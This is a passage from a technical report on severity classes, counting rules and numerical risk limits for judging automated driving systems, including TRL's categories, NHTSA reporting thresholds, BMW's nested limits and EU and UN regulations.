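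The swap then lowers the count for objects and raises the count for people. Whether the vehicle benefits depends on the limits. If the regulator allows two dangerously close passes of people per million hours, the vehicle with 11 cone touches can still meet the limits by replacing one touch with a close pass. If the regulator allows only one in two million hours, the vehicle fails. A separate scale therefore moves the judgement from the ranking to the limits. It needs no injury model and no guess about an impact that didn't happen, so it is practical for logs from public roads.

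### Expected harm

The most complete ranking multiplies the chance that an encounter would have become a collision by the chance that the collision would have injured someone. For a real collision the first factor is 1, so hitting the child always scores higher than nearly hitting the child. The cone touch scores close to zero because a touch at 3 km/h injures nobody. A vehicle could therefore touch thousands of cones without approaching its limit, so a regulator that cares about damage would also need a limit on contacts.

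The hard part of ranking a near miss is estimating how likely a collision was. Suppose the sideways distance between a car and a child is normally distributed across similar passes, with a mean of 20 cm, and a collision has an 80% chance of causing a serious injury. If the standard deviation is 10 cm, about 1 pass in 44 ends in contact, and the expected harm is 0.018 serious injuries per pass. If it is 5 cm, the figures are about 1 in 32,000 and 0.000025. A light bump into another car with a 0.1% chance of serious injury has an expected harm of 0.001, which falls between the two estimates, so whether it ranks above or below the near miss depends on the assumed standard deviation.

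Published measures that combine likelihood and harm don't remove this difficulty. The *Conflict Index* multiplies the energy of a hypothetical collision by e^(−β·PET), where PET is the time between one road user leaving a shared area and the other entering it, and β is a calibration factor that depends on conditions such as the country and visibility. With a PET of 1 second, raising β from 1 to 2 cuts the score by nearly two-thirds. The *Pedestrian Risk Index* multiplies the square of the predicted impact speed by the shortfall in stopping time, and adds up the results over the period when the pedestrian will reach a crossing first and the car can no longer stop before it. Both measures apply only where the two paths cross, so neither can score the risk to a child standing at the kerb.

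Expected harm works best in simulation, because an average over many runs with realistic variation, like BMW's, already includes the danger of near misses. For a single event on a real road, the assessor has to reconstruct that variation afterwards. A separate margin scale looks safer there because it involves less guesswork.

### TRL's seven categories and five collision levels

Reed's report gives a worked example of a scale that includes both collisions and lesser events. He wrote it for low-speed automated vehicles, whose first fleets will be too small for collision statistics to be very informative. He based his categories on the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which researchers recorded 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less severe incidents over about 2 million vehicle-miles.

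| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Contact with any object at any speed, with a measurable transfer of energy | See the levels below |
| Near-collision | Someone has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre | Emergency swerve |
| Safety-critical event | Someone has to take milder avoiding action | Firm braking |
| Proximity conflict | Extraordinarily close, but nobody reacts | Overtaking a cyclist too closely |
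| Non-conflict critical incident | The vehicle raises the risk without any of the above | Veering into an empty oncoming lane |
| Safety-relevant violation | A rule breach that directly affects safety | Running a red light |
| Road rule violation | A breach that only obstructs others | Stopping in a yellow box junction |

Collisions have five levels. Level 1 is a light contact that nobody reports to the police, such as brushing a kerb. Level 2 is unreported property damage, and Level 3 is reported property damage. Level 4 is a reported collision with a possible or slight injury (MAIS 1 or 2), and Level 5 is one with a serious injury (MAIS 3 or higher) or a death.

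The cone touch is a Level 1 collision. The pass is a proximity conflict if neither the car nor the child reacts, but a near-collision if the child jumps back. Reed doesn't present the seven categories as a strict order of severity. A drafter who used them that way would rank the pass as less severe when the ADS failed to detect the child than when it detected the child and swerved.

The collision levels also depend on reporting. The same dented door is Level 2 if the drivers exchange details and Level 3 if one of them calls the police. A slight injury that nobody reports doesn't clearly fit any level. For a pass/fail criterion, the drafter would do better to separate these levels by logged impact speed or repair cost.

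Reed leaves the threshold for a "rapid" manoeuvre to be set for each type of vehicle and use. The 100-Car study treated a control input as normal if it fell within the 99% limits for that road user. Under a similar rule, an ADS that habitually brakes hard would have a higher threshold, so fewer events would count as near-collisions.

Reed judges safety mainly by collisions of Level 3 or worse, and treats everything below as a possible warning of future collisions. This groups the cone touch with the near misses, which is more sensible than ranking every contact above every near miss. He also notes that accidents of different severity may have very different causes, so a low count of cone touches may be weak evidence about the risk to pedestrians. His example responses depend on who was in danger. A fatal crash stops all vehicles of that type within an hour, a near miss with a pedestrian suspends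 operations at that location, and briefly crossing a solid centre line goes into a monthly report.

### Rule breaches and inconsiderate driving

Myers and Saigol leave open which severity levels to assign to rule breaches and inconsiderate driving. Reed's distinction between breaches that affect safety and breaches that only obstruct traffic is a reasonable start.

A traffic violation can happen alongside something worse, as when a vehicle runs a red light and makes a pedestrian jump clear. The assessor should rank that event by the near miss and still count it as a red-light violation. Otherwise, a vehicle could lower its violation count by endangering people while it commits the violations. A violation may also reduce risk. Crossing a solid line to give a child more room is better driving than staying in the lane and passing at 20 cm, so the type of rule broken is a poor guide to severity.

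Inconsiderate driving is harder to rank because its main harm is often delay or confusion. For example, an ADS might confuse the driver behind by braking gently for something human drivers can't see yet. Facts about injuries can't determine whether holding up 200 people for a minute is worse than touching a cone, or whether either is worse than running a red light at an empty junction. Any ranking of these events is therefore a policy choice.

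Even the ranking of the most severe collisions depends on what the scale measures. Reed notes that some insurers rank fatal collisions below serious-injury collisions because severe injuries that people survive can cost more.

### Stops in a live lane

Other drivers may have to avoid a vehicle that stops in a traffic lane after a fault, even if it hits nothing and breaches no margin. TRL classifies such stops by location. Stopping on a railway crossing is a safety-relevant violation, while stopping in a yellow box junction is only a road rule violation. Neither category depends on how long the vehicle stays there.

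Non-collisions can be ranked by their expected harm. Suppose an ADS stops for 10 minutes in a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, so 100 vehicles approach it. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it, and 30% of such collisions cause a serious injury, the expected harm is 0.0003 serious injuries. Stopping for an hour would multiply the expected harm by six. The chance of a collision might be much lower on a slow street in daylight and much higher beyond a blind bend at night.

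The rank of stops also affects what developers build. If stops rank too low, developers can keep the counts of other events down by having the software stop in the lane whenever a situation becomes difficult. Ranking stops too high gives developers a reason to keep a faulty vehicle moving. BSI's *Enabling safe adoption of automated vehicles through best practice* says that current standards don't cover the variety of real situations in which a vehicle has to stop. BSI asked people in the industry what they need from a framework for *minimal-risk manoeuvres*, the actions that bring a vehicle to a minimal risk condition, including how the triggering event should affect the choice of manoeuvre.

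The ranking also depends on the trigger. A vehicle that has lost one of several cameras could probably drive 500 m to a lay-by at 20 km/h. That takes 90 seconds, so stopping in the lane for 10 minutes would be a poor choice. If the vehicle's brakes are failing, the same stop might be the least dangerous option.

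## Counting rules that keep an outcome in its class

Under threshold wording, a developer gains nothing from a worse outcome, but can still gain by recording an outcome as milder than it was or leaving it out. The proof that a worse outcome can't help takes the list of events as given. If a developer logs a serious injury as a contact, the count of serious injuries falls by one and the counts at the two lower thresholds stay the same. If the developer leaves the event out, all three counts fall.

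Counting rules close this gap, but each has a drawback, usually extra work or a slight overcount. A drafter should settle the rules before setting any limits, because a given limit is harder to meet when the counting is stricter.

### Classes and encounters

Each severity class should also include every worse outcome, and so should the classes in the databases that supply the counts. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European approval of the driver-assistance system FSD (Supervised), uses separate classes. It classes a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, and as minor if it doesn't but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A minor collision would therefore drop out of the minor count if it were severe enough to set off a restraint.

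If major and minor collisions are reported separately, a reader can add them to get the number that were minor or worse. On North American highways from January to October 2025, Tesla recorded 142 major collisions and about 482 minor ones in 1,206 million miles with the system on. The total is about 624, or 0.52 per million miles. Nested counts overlap, so a reader who adds 624 and 142 counts the major collisions twice.

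The assessor should also count each encounter once, at the worst outcome anyone suffers in it, including harm after the first contact and injuries that doctors find later. An assessor who stopped at the first impact would miss the dragging in the Cruise crash. The rule also prevents double counting. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which explains recent changes to American crash reporting, several companies used to report the same crash, and the duplicates sometimes caused confusion. Now only one of them has to report it, unless another has materially different information.

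To apply the rule, the drafter has to define when an encounter ends. Suppose an ADS follows too closely for 10 seconds, drops back for 5 seconds, and repeats this for three minutes. If an encounter ends once the margin has held for 3 seconds, the vehicle has 12 margin violations. If the margin has to hold for 10 seconds, the vehicle has one. A vehicle that never drops back has one violation under either definition, so under the first it would look better than the vehicle that keeps correcting itself. The drafter can prevent this by starting a new encounter after every 10 seconds of continuous violation, which gives the vehicle that never drops back 18 violations.

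The assessor has to keep records open because some injuries are diagnosed late. Britain's Department for Transport closes its casualty database on a set date, so a coroner's verdict that arrives afterwards doesn't change the record. This keeps past figures and the baselines for monitoring progress stable. The department expects few late changes, and a few hardly affect national totals. But if the limit is one serious injury per million hours, a single late diagnosis could determine whether a system meets it. A drafter could require each record to stay open for 90 days, say, and the assessor to wait until the last one closes before giving a result.

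### Activation windows

When a person can take over from the ADS, the simplest rule is to count the system as driving if it was active at any time within a fixed period before impact. Crashes like those that followed the late Autopilot handovers then stay in the system's record.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash was over. It also covers failed attempts to switch the system on. Tesla uses a window of five seconds before the crash, to allow for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take control.

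A five-second window may be too short. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA had enough data on 109 crashes to work out when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, this was at least five seconds before impact, including 19 where it was more than ten. These are not handover times, and many of the drivers may not have been paying attention. But the figures show that a dangerous situation can begin well before a five-second window opens. If a driver takes control seven seconds before impact and can't recover from a situation the system created, the crash falls outside Tesla's window but inside NHTSA's.

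A longer window also counts crashes that the person caused after taking over. If a driver takes over twice in each hour of automated driving, a 30-second window adds one minute of human driving, or 1.7%, and a five-second window adds 0.3%. If the person crashes as often as the system does, the crash count rises by the same percentages. Even if the risk is five times as high just after a takeover, the 30-second window adds only about 8%, and the system may be responsible for some of that extra risk. The 30-second window therefore seems the better choice unless takeovers are very frequent. At 20 takeovers an hour, it would add 17% to the count even without any extra risk.

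A drafter could instead assign the whole encounter to whoever was driving when the margin first fell below its minimum. That follows the cause more closely but requires a complete log, so the fixed window is still useful as a fallback when the log is incomplete.

### Reporting thresholds

A reporting threshold determines which events are recorded. Thresholds differ so much that counts from two schemes are rarely comparable.

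| Scheme | Window | Least serious event covered | More serious class |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Order, ADS | 30 s | Damage above $1,000, or any lesser damage if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object | Death, transport to hospital for treatment, a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck, airbag deployment, or a vehicle towed away |
| General Order, driver assistance | 30 s | Same as the more serious class | As above, but without tow-aways |
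| Tesla | 5 s | Speed change of 8 km/h | Airbag or other single-use restraint |
| British police records | None | Any injury on a public road that the police record | Serious injury or death |

Under the General Order, companies must report the more serious class of crashes within five days and the others monthly. A crash on the five-day list doesn't also go on the monthly list, so the number of monthly reports can fall because crashes have become worse. Only the sum of both lists counts every crash at or above the lower reporting threshold.

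The third amendment took effect in June 2025. Before then, NHTSA explains, companies had to report every ADS crash. Now, if a crash does $900 of damage, a company has to report it if its ADS vehicle reversed into another car, but not if a human driver reversed into its parked ADS vehicle. The amended threshold therefore includes a rough test of fault for minor crashes. A company's count could fall between 2024 and 2026 without any change in how its vehicles drive.

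Lower reporting thresholds mean more paperwork. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the requirement, although part of the drop comes from shorter forms, fewer duplicate reports and more practice.

A high threshold can exclude some of the worst crashes if it measures the wrong thing. A car barely slows when it hits a pedestrian, so even a fatal collision falls into neither of Tesla's classes unless the impact sets off a restraint. The General Order covers any strike on a pedestrian.

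Thresholds also affect comparisons with human drivers. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, which would make the true human rates 2.5 and about 1.5 times the police figures, respectively. In Britain, according to the Department for Transport, drivers who exchange details have no legal duty to report a collision, even if someone is hurt. Comparing an ADS's complete log with either country's police records would therefore make the ADS look worse than it is, especially for minor crashes.

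### Collisions that other people cause

Some crashes reveal little about the ADS because the vehicle could hardly have avoided them, such as when a lorry hits it from behind while it waits at a red light. Werling and colleagues therefore exclude collisions from BMW's evaluation if another road user's misconduct caused them and the system could not have prevented them. A collision that another driver caused still counts if the system could have avoided it.

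Excluding unavoidable collisions makes the count more sensitive to the developer's work. Suppose a vehicle has 10 unavoidable collisions and 4 avoidable ones in a million hours. If the developer halves the avoidable ones, the full count falls by a seventh, from 14 to 12, but the filtered count falls by half, from 4 to 2. The full count also depends partly on local traffic, so the same vehicle might pass in one city and fail in another.

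If a regulator excludes crashes that the ADS did not cause, the human baseline has to exclude crashes in the same way. Suppose every crash involves two cars and is caused by one of the drivers. Drivers are then involved, on average, in twice as many crashes as they cause. An ADS that drives exactly as well as they do might be involved in 100 crashes and cause 50. If the regulator compares those 50 with the 100 crashes that human drivers are involved in over the same number of hours, the ADS looks twice as safe as the humans. The regulator can avoid this error by counting each human crash once and dividing by the hours that all cars drive.

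Deciding what the system could have prevented is harder. Suppose an ADS is travelling at 20 m/s when a car doing 12 m/s cuts in 10 metres ahead. If the ADS brakes at once, it must decelerate at 3.2 m/s² to avoid a collision. After half a second it needs 5.3 m/s², and after a full second 16 m/s², which an ordinary car can't achieve. The collision is therefore preventable if the assessor assumes a half-second reaction, but not a full second. An ADS that slowed down when the other car began to drift across might not have needed to brake hard.

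The exclusion can also reopen the loophole that threshold wording closes, because a collision can leave the ADS with a better record than a near miss. If the ADS narrowly misses the car, a collision was clearly preventable, so the margin violation stays in the count. If it hits the car and the developer persuades the assessor that nothing could have prevented the collision, the event disappears from every count.

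Legal fault is an even worse basis for excluding crashes. In its 2020 safety figures, Tesla reported that another vehicle had hit the Tesla from behind in more than 35% of Autopilot crashes. Many were probably the other driver's fault alone, but excluding them all could also remove crashes caused by a car braking hard for a shadow, for which police would usually blame the driver behind. The General Order treats a vehicle as involved in a crash if its braking or steering contributed to the crash, even if the vehicle touched nothing.

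Tesla counted crashes in those figures regardless of fault. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman calls this good practice for a main claim about safety, although he criticises Tesla's comparisons on other grounds. For 793,000 miles of engineering tests in Europe, however, Tesla reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance", so there may have been collisions with other causes.

The safer rule is to keep every collision in the main counts and add a fault label. The regulator can then set a second limit on collisions that the system caused or could have prevented. Myers and Saigol similarly use fault to decide which test applies to a collision rather than whether it counts. However, the main limit must then allow for collisions that no driver could have avoided.

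### Missing data

If the evidence doesn't settle which of two classes an event belongs in, the assessor should choose the higher one. Otherwise a developer benefits when a recorder fails or nobody follows up an injury. NHTSA applies a similar principle to reporting. A company's duty to report begins when it learns of alleged facts that meet the criteria, even if it hasn't verified them.

Missing data can also look like a good result. In Tesla's tables, cars without active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, average 0.000 minor collisions a day over 304 days because the company doesn't log minor collisions for those cars. Tesla therefore leaves them out of its comparisons.

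Applied too literally, the rule would fail vehicles because of missing information. Suppose a vehicle has 8 light contacts in a million hours, and in three of them the other driver leaves without giving any details. Recording all three as serious injuries would put the vehicle over a limit of one. The rule should therefore assign each unknown outcome to the highest class that the remaining evidence leaves plausible. A log that shows two cars touching at 3 km/h is enough to rule out a serious injury for practical purposes. Allowing the developer to lower a class later by producing evidence also gives it a reason to look for that evidence.

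### When the severity rules change

As with simulated crashes, the assessor should keep the severity rules for recorded injuries fixed and rescore old events if the rules change. British casualty statistics show how much a change in classification can alter the counts when the injuries stay the same.

Police officers in Britain used to judge for themselves whether a casualty's injuries were slight or serious. The Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* (2024) reports that many forces have moved to injury-based recording, in which the officer picks the injuries from a list and software classifies the casualty by the worst one. A broken arm or a deep cut is serious, while whiplash and bruising are slight. About half of England's forces switched to one such system in late 2015 and early 2016, and 33 forces in Great Britain had adopted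 injury-based recording by the end of 2024.

The department's early analysis suggested that the change had added 5% to 15% to the national total of serious injuries. The share of casualties classed as serious also rose, because the software moved casualties up from the slight class. The average effect must have been larger in the forces that switched, since the national total included forces that had not. The National Police Chiefs' Council (2017) said that serious injuries had been more likely to be under-reported before the change.

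Results differed widely between police forces. Serious casualties rose markedly in London's Metropolitan Police area but stayed fairly stable in Durham, where the old system was similar and the force had few enough casualties to check the severity of each one, so no single correction factor would have suited both forces.

The Office for National Statistics therefore built a statistical model of how the police would have classed each casualty under injury-based recording. The Department for Transport's *Update to severity adjustments methodology* describes it as a logistic regression with a separate trend for each force. The model gives every non-fatal casualty since 2004 a probability of being serious, and the adjusted total is the sum of these probabilities. The department publishes the adjusted and unadjusted figures side by side. Pont, writing for Britain's statistics regulator, judged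 the adjusted figures good enough to be accredited official statistics.

The adjusted figures still change when statisticians refit the model. One update changed the national annual trends by less than 0.5%, but changed the figures for forces that had switched in 2019 by between 2% and 8%. The first injury-based data from Northamptonshire had such a large and unexplained effect that the Department for Transport treated the force as if it had not switched. Wales now has the same problem because two of its four forces are changing systems, and the Welsh Government's *Chief statistician’s update* (2026) describes tests of two adjustment models.

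Until 2020, the main injury-based system also used hospital admission to classify casualties. After that rule ended, statisticians applied the new one to cases as far back as 2012, which lowered the adjusted number of serious casualties by 2% to 3%. They could do this because the records listed the injuries as well as the class. An ADS assessor should likewise keep the raw data for each event, such as speeds, masses and who was hit, so that a new model can be applied to old crashes.

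Freezing a model means keeping its known errors until the next revision. Rescoring can turn an earlier pass into a fail, so the drafter should state in advance whether a vehicle already on the road would lose its approval.

Under separate limits, a change like the British one would also lower the count of slight injuries, so a fleet could appear to have improved.

### Who assigns the class

Someone other than the developer should assign the class, since the developer gains from a milder one. Injury-based recording is a useful model because the officer reports the injury and the software applies a fixed rule. A regulator could require logs and injury reports from the developer and run them through published software. A person would still have to judge causes, missing evidence and where an encounter ends.

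NHTSA allows companies to request confidentiality for the written account of a crash, although it doesn't have to agree. Fortune (2026), reporting on Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, notes that the company can leave out the narrative on these grounds. Journalists at Electrek have been matching Tesla's redacted reports to fatal crashes in the news, one at a time. An outsider with only the redacted report can see the reported severity of a crash but can't check the sequence of events behind it.

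An assessor bound by confidentiality can see everything without publishing it. For its European application, Tesla froze its collision data in October 2025 and had them audited with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The audit checked whether the system or the driver was in control, removed duplicate events and compared the collisions with vehicle logs. It took several months, which is a drawback for a developer that updates its software more often than that.

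### One encounter under each rule

Suppose an ADS is following a van at 36 km/h with a half-second time gap, which is below its minimum. The person in the driver's seat takes over. Eight seconds later, the van's driver brakes sharply for no obvious reason. The car hits the van, which rolls forward and knocks over a cyclist. She rides away, but tells the company the next day that her arm is broken. The company never obtains a medical record. The regulator's injury list classes a broken arm as serious.

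Under all the rules, this counts as one encounter with a serious injury and adds one to each threshold count. The table shows what happens if the assessor drops only one rule.

| Rule dropped | What goes on record | Margin violations or worse | Contacts or worse | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A serious injury | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "This or worse" | A serious injury, under its own limit only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
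| Worst outcome of the encounter | The first contact, with the van | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation window | A margin violation, because a person was driving at impact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Collisions count whoever caused them | Nothing, because the van's driver caused the crash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher class for missing data | A contact, because no medical record confirms the injury | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen severity rules | A contact, because a new list classes broken arms as slight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
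| Outside assessor | A contact, because the company decides that the cyclist fell by herself | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A five-second window would give the same result as no window, since the driver took control eight seconds before impact. Four of the other omissions produce identical counts, so an auditor who sees only the totals can't tell which rule the assessor dropped, or even that one is missing. The record of each encounter should therefore include the evidence and the reason for assigning its class.

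## Setting the limits and dividing them among scenarios

The limits of 100, 10 and 1 per million hours in the earlier examples were illustrative. To set real values, a regulator can start from how often human drivers crash, from the record of a comparable service such as human-driven buses, or from a fixed rate that it thinks society will accept. It then has to divide each limit among the situations in which engineers test the vehicle. A mistake in this division can make the total far too lenient, even if every individual limit looks strict.

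### Where the numbers come from

A common choice, according to Werling and colleagues, is a *positive risk balance*, which requires that using the ADS reduces risk on average compared with human driving. The result depends on which human driving the regulator compares it with. Suppose people have 10 fatal crashes per billion hours on all roads, but only 2 in slow motorway traffic. A traffic-jam system with 5 would have half the average human rate but 2.5 times the rate of the driving it replaces. Werling and colleagues note that a developer who restricts where a system can operate may therefore face a stricter limit, if human drivers have fewer accidents in the remaining conditions.

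A narrower version of the same idea is to compare the automated vehicle with a similar service. A driverless shuttle would have to be as safe as a human-driven bus on the same kind of route, and such a bus may be much safer than a private car.

A fixed limit, like HSE's for accidents that kill 50 people or more, can be set without data on human drivers and doesn't change when they improve. But a limit that is too strict can keep a useful vehicle off the road. If human drivers have 10 fatal crashes per billion hours, a limit of 1 would exclude a vehicle that has 5, even though it would halve the number of fatal crashes. A limit of 50 would allow a vehicle four times as dangerous as a human driver.

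Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose a method for using such limits but deliberately leave the values open. They expect politics to determine the most risk that society and customers will accept, and say that the limits should also be consistent with the state of the art. They admit that writing down how many people a vehicle may kill or injure per hour may seem controversial. They reply that existing standards already imply such numbers, and that leaving them implicit can hide weaknesses.

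### BMW's three limits

Werling and colleagues turn their invented injury counts for human drivers into an hourly rate. For severe injuries or worse, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours give 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the rates for the other two levels follow in the same way. At each level, the system then has to satisfy

k_s · λ_system < λ_human,

where k_s is a safety factor greater than 1. The last column of the table assumes a factor of 2.

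| Injury level | Number in 10⁹ hours | Human rate per hour | System must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or worse | 900 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Severe or worse | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fatal | 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose a system's rates at the three severity levels are 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 3.0 × 10⁻⁹. It is safer than human drivers at every level and has 70% fewer deaths. It still fails because twice its rate of severe injuries or worse is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, just above the human rate. Its low death rate can't make up for this, although it might in a weighted total.

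Werling and colleagues add the factor to be on the safe side, and there are at least two reasons to want one. First, the human rate is uncertain, especially for deaths. A count of 10 in a billion hours could easily have been 7 or 13 by chance. Second, the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. If they account for 2% of driving hours and 30% of fatal crashes, the rate for everyone else is about 71% of the average (70% ÷ 98%). A factor of 1.4 would only bring the limit down to that rate, leaving no margin for errors in the data. A drafter who chooses a factor of 2 should therefore say how much of it is for each purpose.

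### Limits that do nothing

Threshold limits must not rise with severity. The count of light injuries or worse includes severe injuries, so any vehicle that meets the limit on that count also meets an equal or higher limit on severe injuries.

Human rates at nested levels can't rise with severity, but the limits can if the drafter uses different safety factors. Suppose a regulator wants far fewer minor crashes and sets k_s at 10 for light injuries or worse and at just over 1 for severe injuries or worse. The limits are then 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the second is redundant because severe injuries also count toward the first. This makes no vehicle more dangerous, but the published limit on severe injuries is misleading because the effective limit is 9.0 × 10⁻⁸. Limits can also rise with severity if the drafter takes light injuries from police records that miss many of them and severe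 injuries from more complete hospital records.

Even when limits are in the right order, one of them can have almost no effect. With limits of 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ for light injuries or worse and 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ for severe injuries or worse, a vehicle that met the first would fail the second only if more than eight in nine of its injuries were severe. In BMW's example, the proportion for human drivers is one in six. A drafter can check for this problem by comparing the ratio of each pair of neighbouring limits with a realistic proportion like this one.

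### The European Union's single figure

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles and cars that park themselves in a car park. It requires the overall risk to occupants and other road users to be no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, and defines any higher risk as unreasonable.

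A footnote to the technical annex of the regulation, as published in 2022, suggests an "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation", based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure is not binding, and a manufacturer can use other metrics and methods if it shows that they lead to no unreasonable risk compared with similar services. The Commission has since amended the regulation, so a drafter citing the figure should check the consolidated version of March 2026.

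A rate of 10⁻⁷ is one death in 10 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each running ten hours a day, would reach that total in about 2.7 years. The footnote defines the rate in deaths rather than fatal crashes, so a bus crash that kills 20 people uses up as much of the allowance as 20 crashes that each kill one.

The footnote sets only one threshold, for deaths, and has no figure for anything less severe. A worse outcome can't improve the result because there is no class above death for an event to move into. But a vehicle that seriously injured someone every 10,000 hours would meet the threshold as long as nobody died. The definition of unreasonable risk still covers those injuries, since it refers to the overall level of risk, but an authority that wanted to refuse approval because of them would have no numerical limit to cite.

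The regulation also contains prescriptive tests that define which collisions the vehicle should have been able to prevent, which a rate limit does not do. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, for example, the ADS must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if the time-to-collision is above 0.94 seconds. If passengers are standing or unbelted, the threshold is 1.9 seconds, because the regulation then assumes braking at 2.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². This requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

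In the earlier example, a car cuts in 10 metres ahead at a closing speed of 8 m/s (29 km/h), so the time-to-collision is 1.25 seconds. An ADS would have to avoid that collision if its passengers were belted, but not if they were standing. The EU's approach therefore resembles Myers and Saigol's in setting strict rules for avoidable collisions and a rate for the rest, but the suggested rate covers only deaths.

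### The United Nations regulation

A UN agency announced the adoption of global rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally sent governments the text of draft Regulation No. 185, on approving vehicles with automated driving systems. The regulation will come into force six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

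The central principle is that an ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports from a companion draft. Manufacturers must support this with a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the companion draft's "center of gravity". According to records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told a UN session in March that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

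Those records contain no limit in events per hour, for either one severity level or several. The summary of a proposed interpretation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* doesn't contain one either. The proposal treats the competent and careful driver as a general standard of comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, and could use a reference driver, rules of behaviour or several approaches together. The proposal includes no presumption that any one approach is better.

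On this evidence, the regulation leaves manufacturers to set the numerical limits. One company could present a single limit on deaths, as the EU footnote suggests, and another three nested limits like BMW's. An authority would have to decide whether the two arguments show the same level of safety. Guidance could narrow the choice, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that the group still expected to restructure and refine for a September meeting. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises papers for an October meeting, in which the United Kingdom pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no specific provisions for assessing them.

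BMW's form seems the best of the three for writing a pass/fail criterion because it limits injuries as well as deaths and already has the "or worse" wording. A drafter could still use the EU's figure as an upper bound on the fatal limit.

### From driving hours to scenario hours

A limit per hour of driving doesn't directly show a tester how well the vehicle has to do in a simulated cut-in or snowstorm. The conversion uses exposure. Let e be the share of driving time that a scenario takes up, and let l be the highest rate of events that the vehicle may have during the scenario. In T hours of driving, the vehicle spends eT hours in the scenario, so it may have l × eT events there. The criterion allows λT. Setting the two equal gives

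l = λ/e.

If λ is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the vehicle spends 1% of its time in snow, it is allowed up to 10⁻⁵ events per hour of snow. For a short scenario, it is easier to limit the chance of an event in each encounter. This chance must not exceed λ/f, where f is the number of encounters per hour. If the vehicle meets the scenario once every 50 hours, f is 0.02 and the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter.

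Werling and colleagues at BMW calculate how often the system may fail to react. They multiply the number of encounters per hour by the chance that the system behaves wrongly, the chance that this leads to a collision, and the chance that the collision causes an injury of the given level. They allow 10⁻⁹ fatal injuries per hour for their partly blocked lane, which the car meets once in 50 hours. If the system fails to react, the car always crashes, and 10% of these crashes are fatal. The system may therefore fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or once in two million encounters.

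In a longer scenario, such as following a truck, the system has to perform correctly throughout. For such a scenario, Werling and colleagues replace the first two factors with the share of driving time spent in it and the number of failures per hour of that time.

These conversions depend on an accurate figure for exposure. If a tester assumes the vehicle spends 1% of its time in snow and the true figure is 4%, a vehicle that just meets the scenario limit has four times the permitted rate on the road. Warg and colleagues point out that exposure to snow varies by season, and that the number of pedestrians running across a street probably varies by time and place. A national average may therefore be wrong for the town where a fleet operates.

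Exposure also depends on how the ADS drives. A vehicle that leaves longer gaps rarely needs to brake hard, so it meets fewer emergencies than a human driver on the same road. Warg and colleagues warn that treating exposure as a given can lead to circular reasoning, because the design an engineer is trying to justify also determines the exposure. A tester should measure e for the vehicle under assessment, and again after any change that affects how it drives.

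### Why a full limit for every scenario is too lenient

Myers and Saigol's criterion gives each functional scenario the whole of λ to itself, so the total depends on how many scenarios there are.

Suppose λ is 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving and cut-ins take up 2% of driving time, so the vehicle is allowed 5 × 10⁻⁶ events per hour of cut-ins. Its actual rate is 8 × 10⁻⁶, so it fails. A tester then splits the scenario into cut-ins from the left and from the right, each with 1% of driving time. The limit for each is now 10⁻⁵, and the vehicle passes both with the same rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶. The split has doubled the rate allowed across all cut-ins from 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving.

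If each of 200 scenarios is allowed 10⁻⁷ events per hour, the total allowance is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one event in 50,000 hours. If the limit is for severe injuries or worse, this total is over 130 times the human rate in BMW's example. A tester who adds scenarios to make the assessment more thorough unintentionally raises the total allowance.

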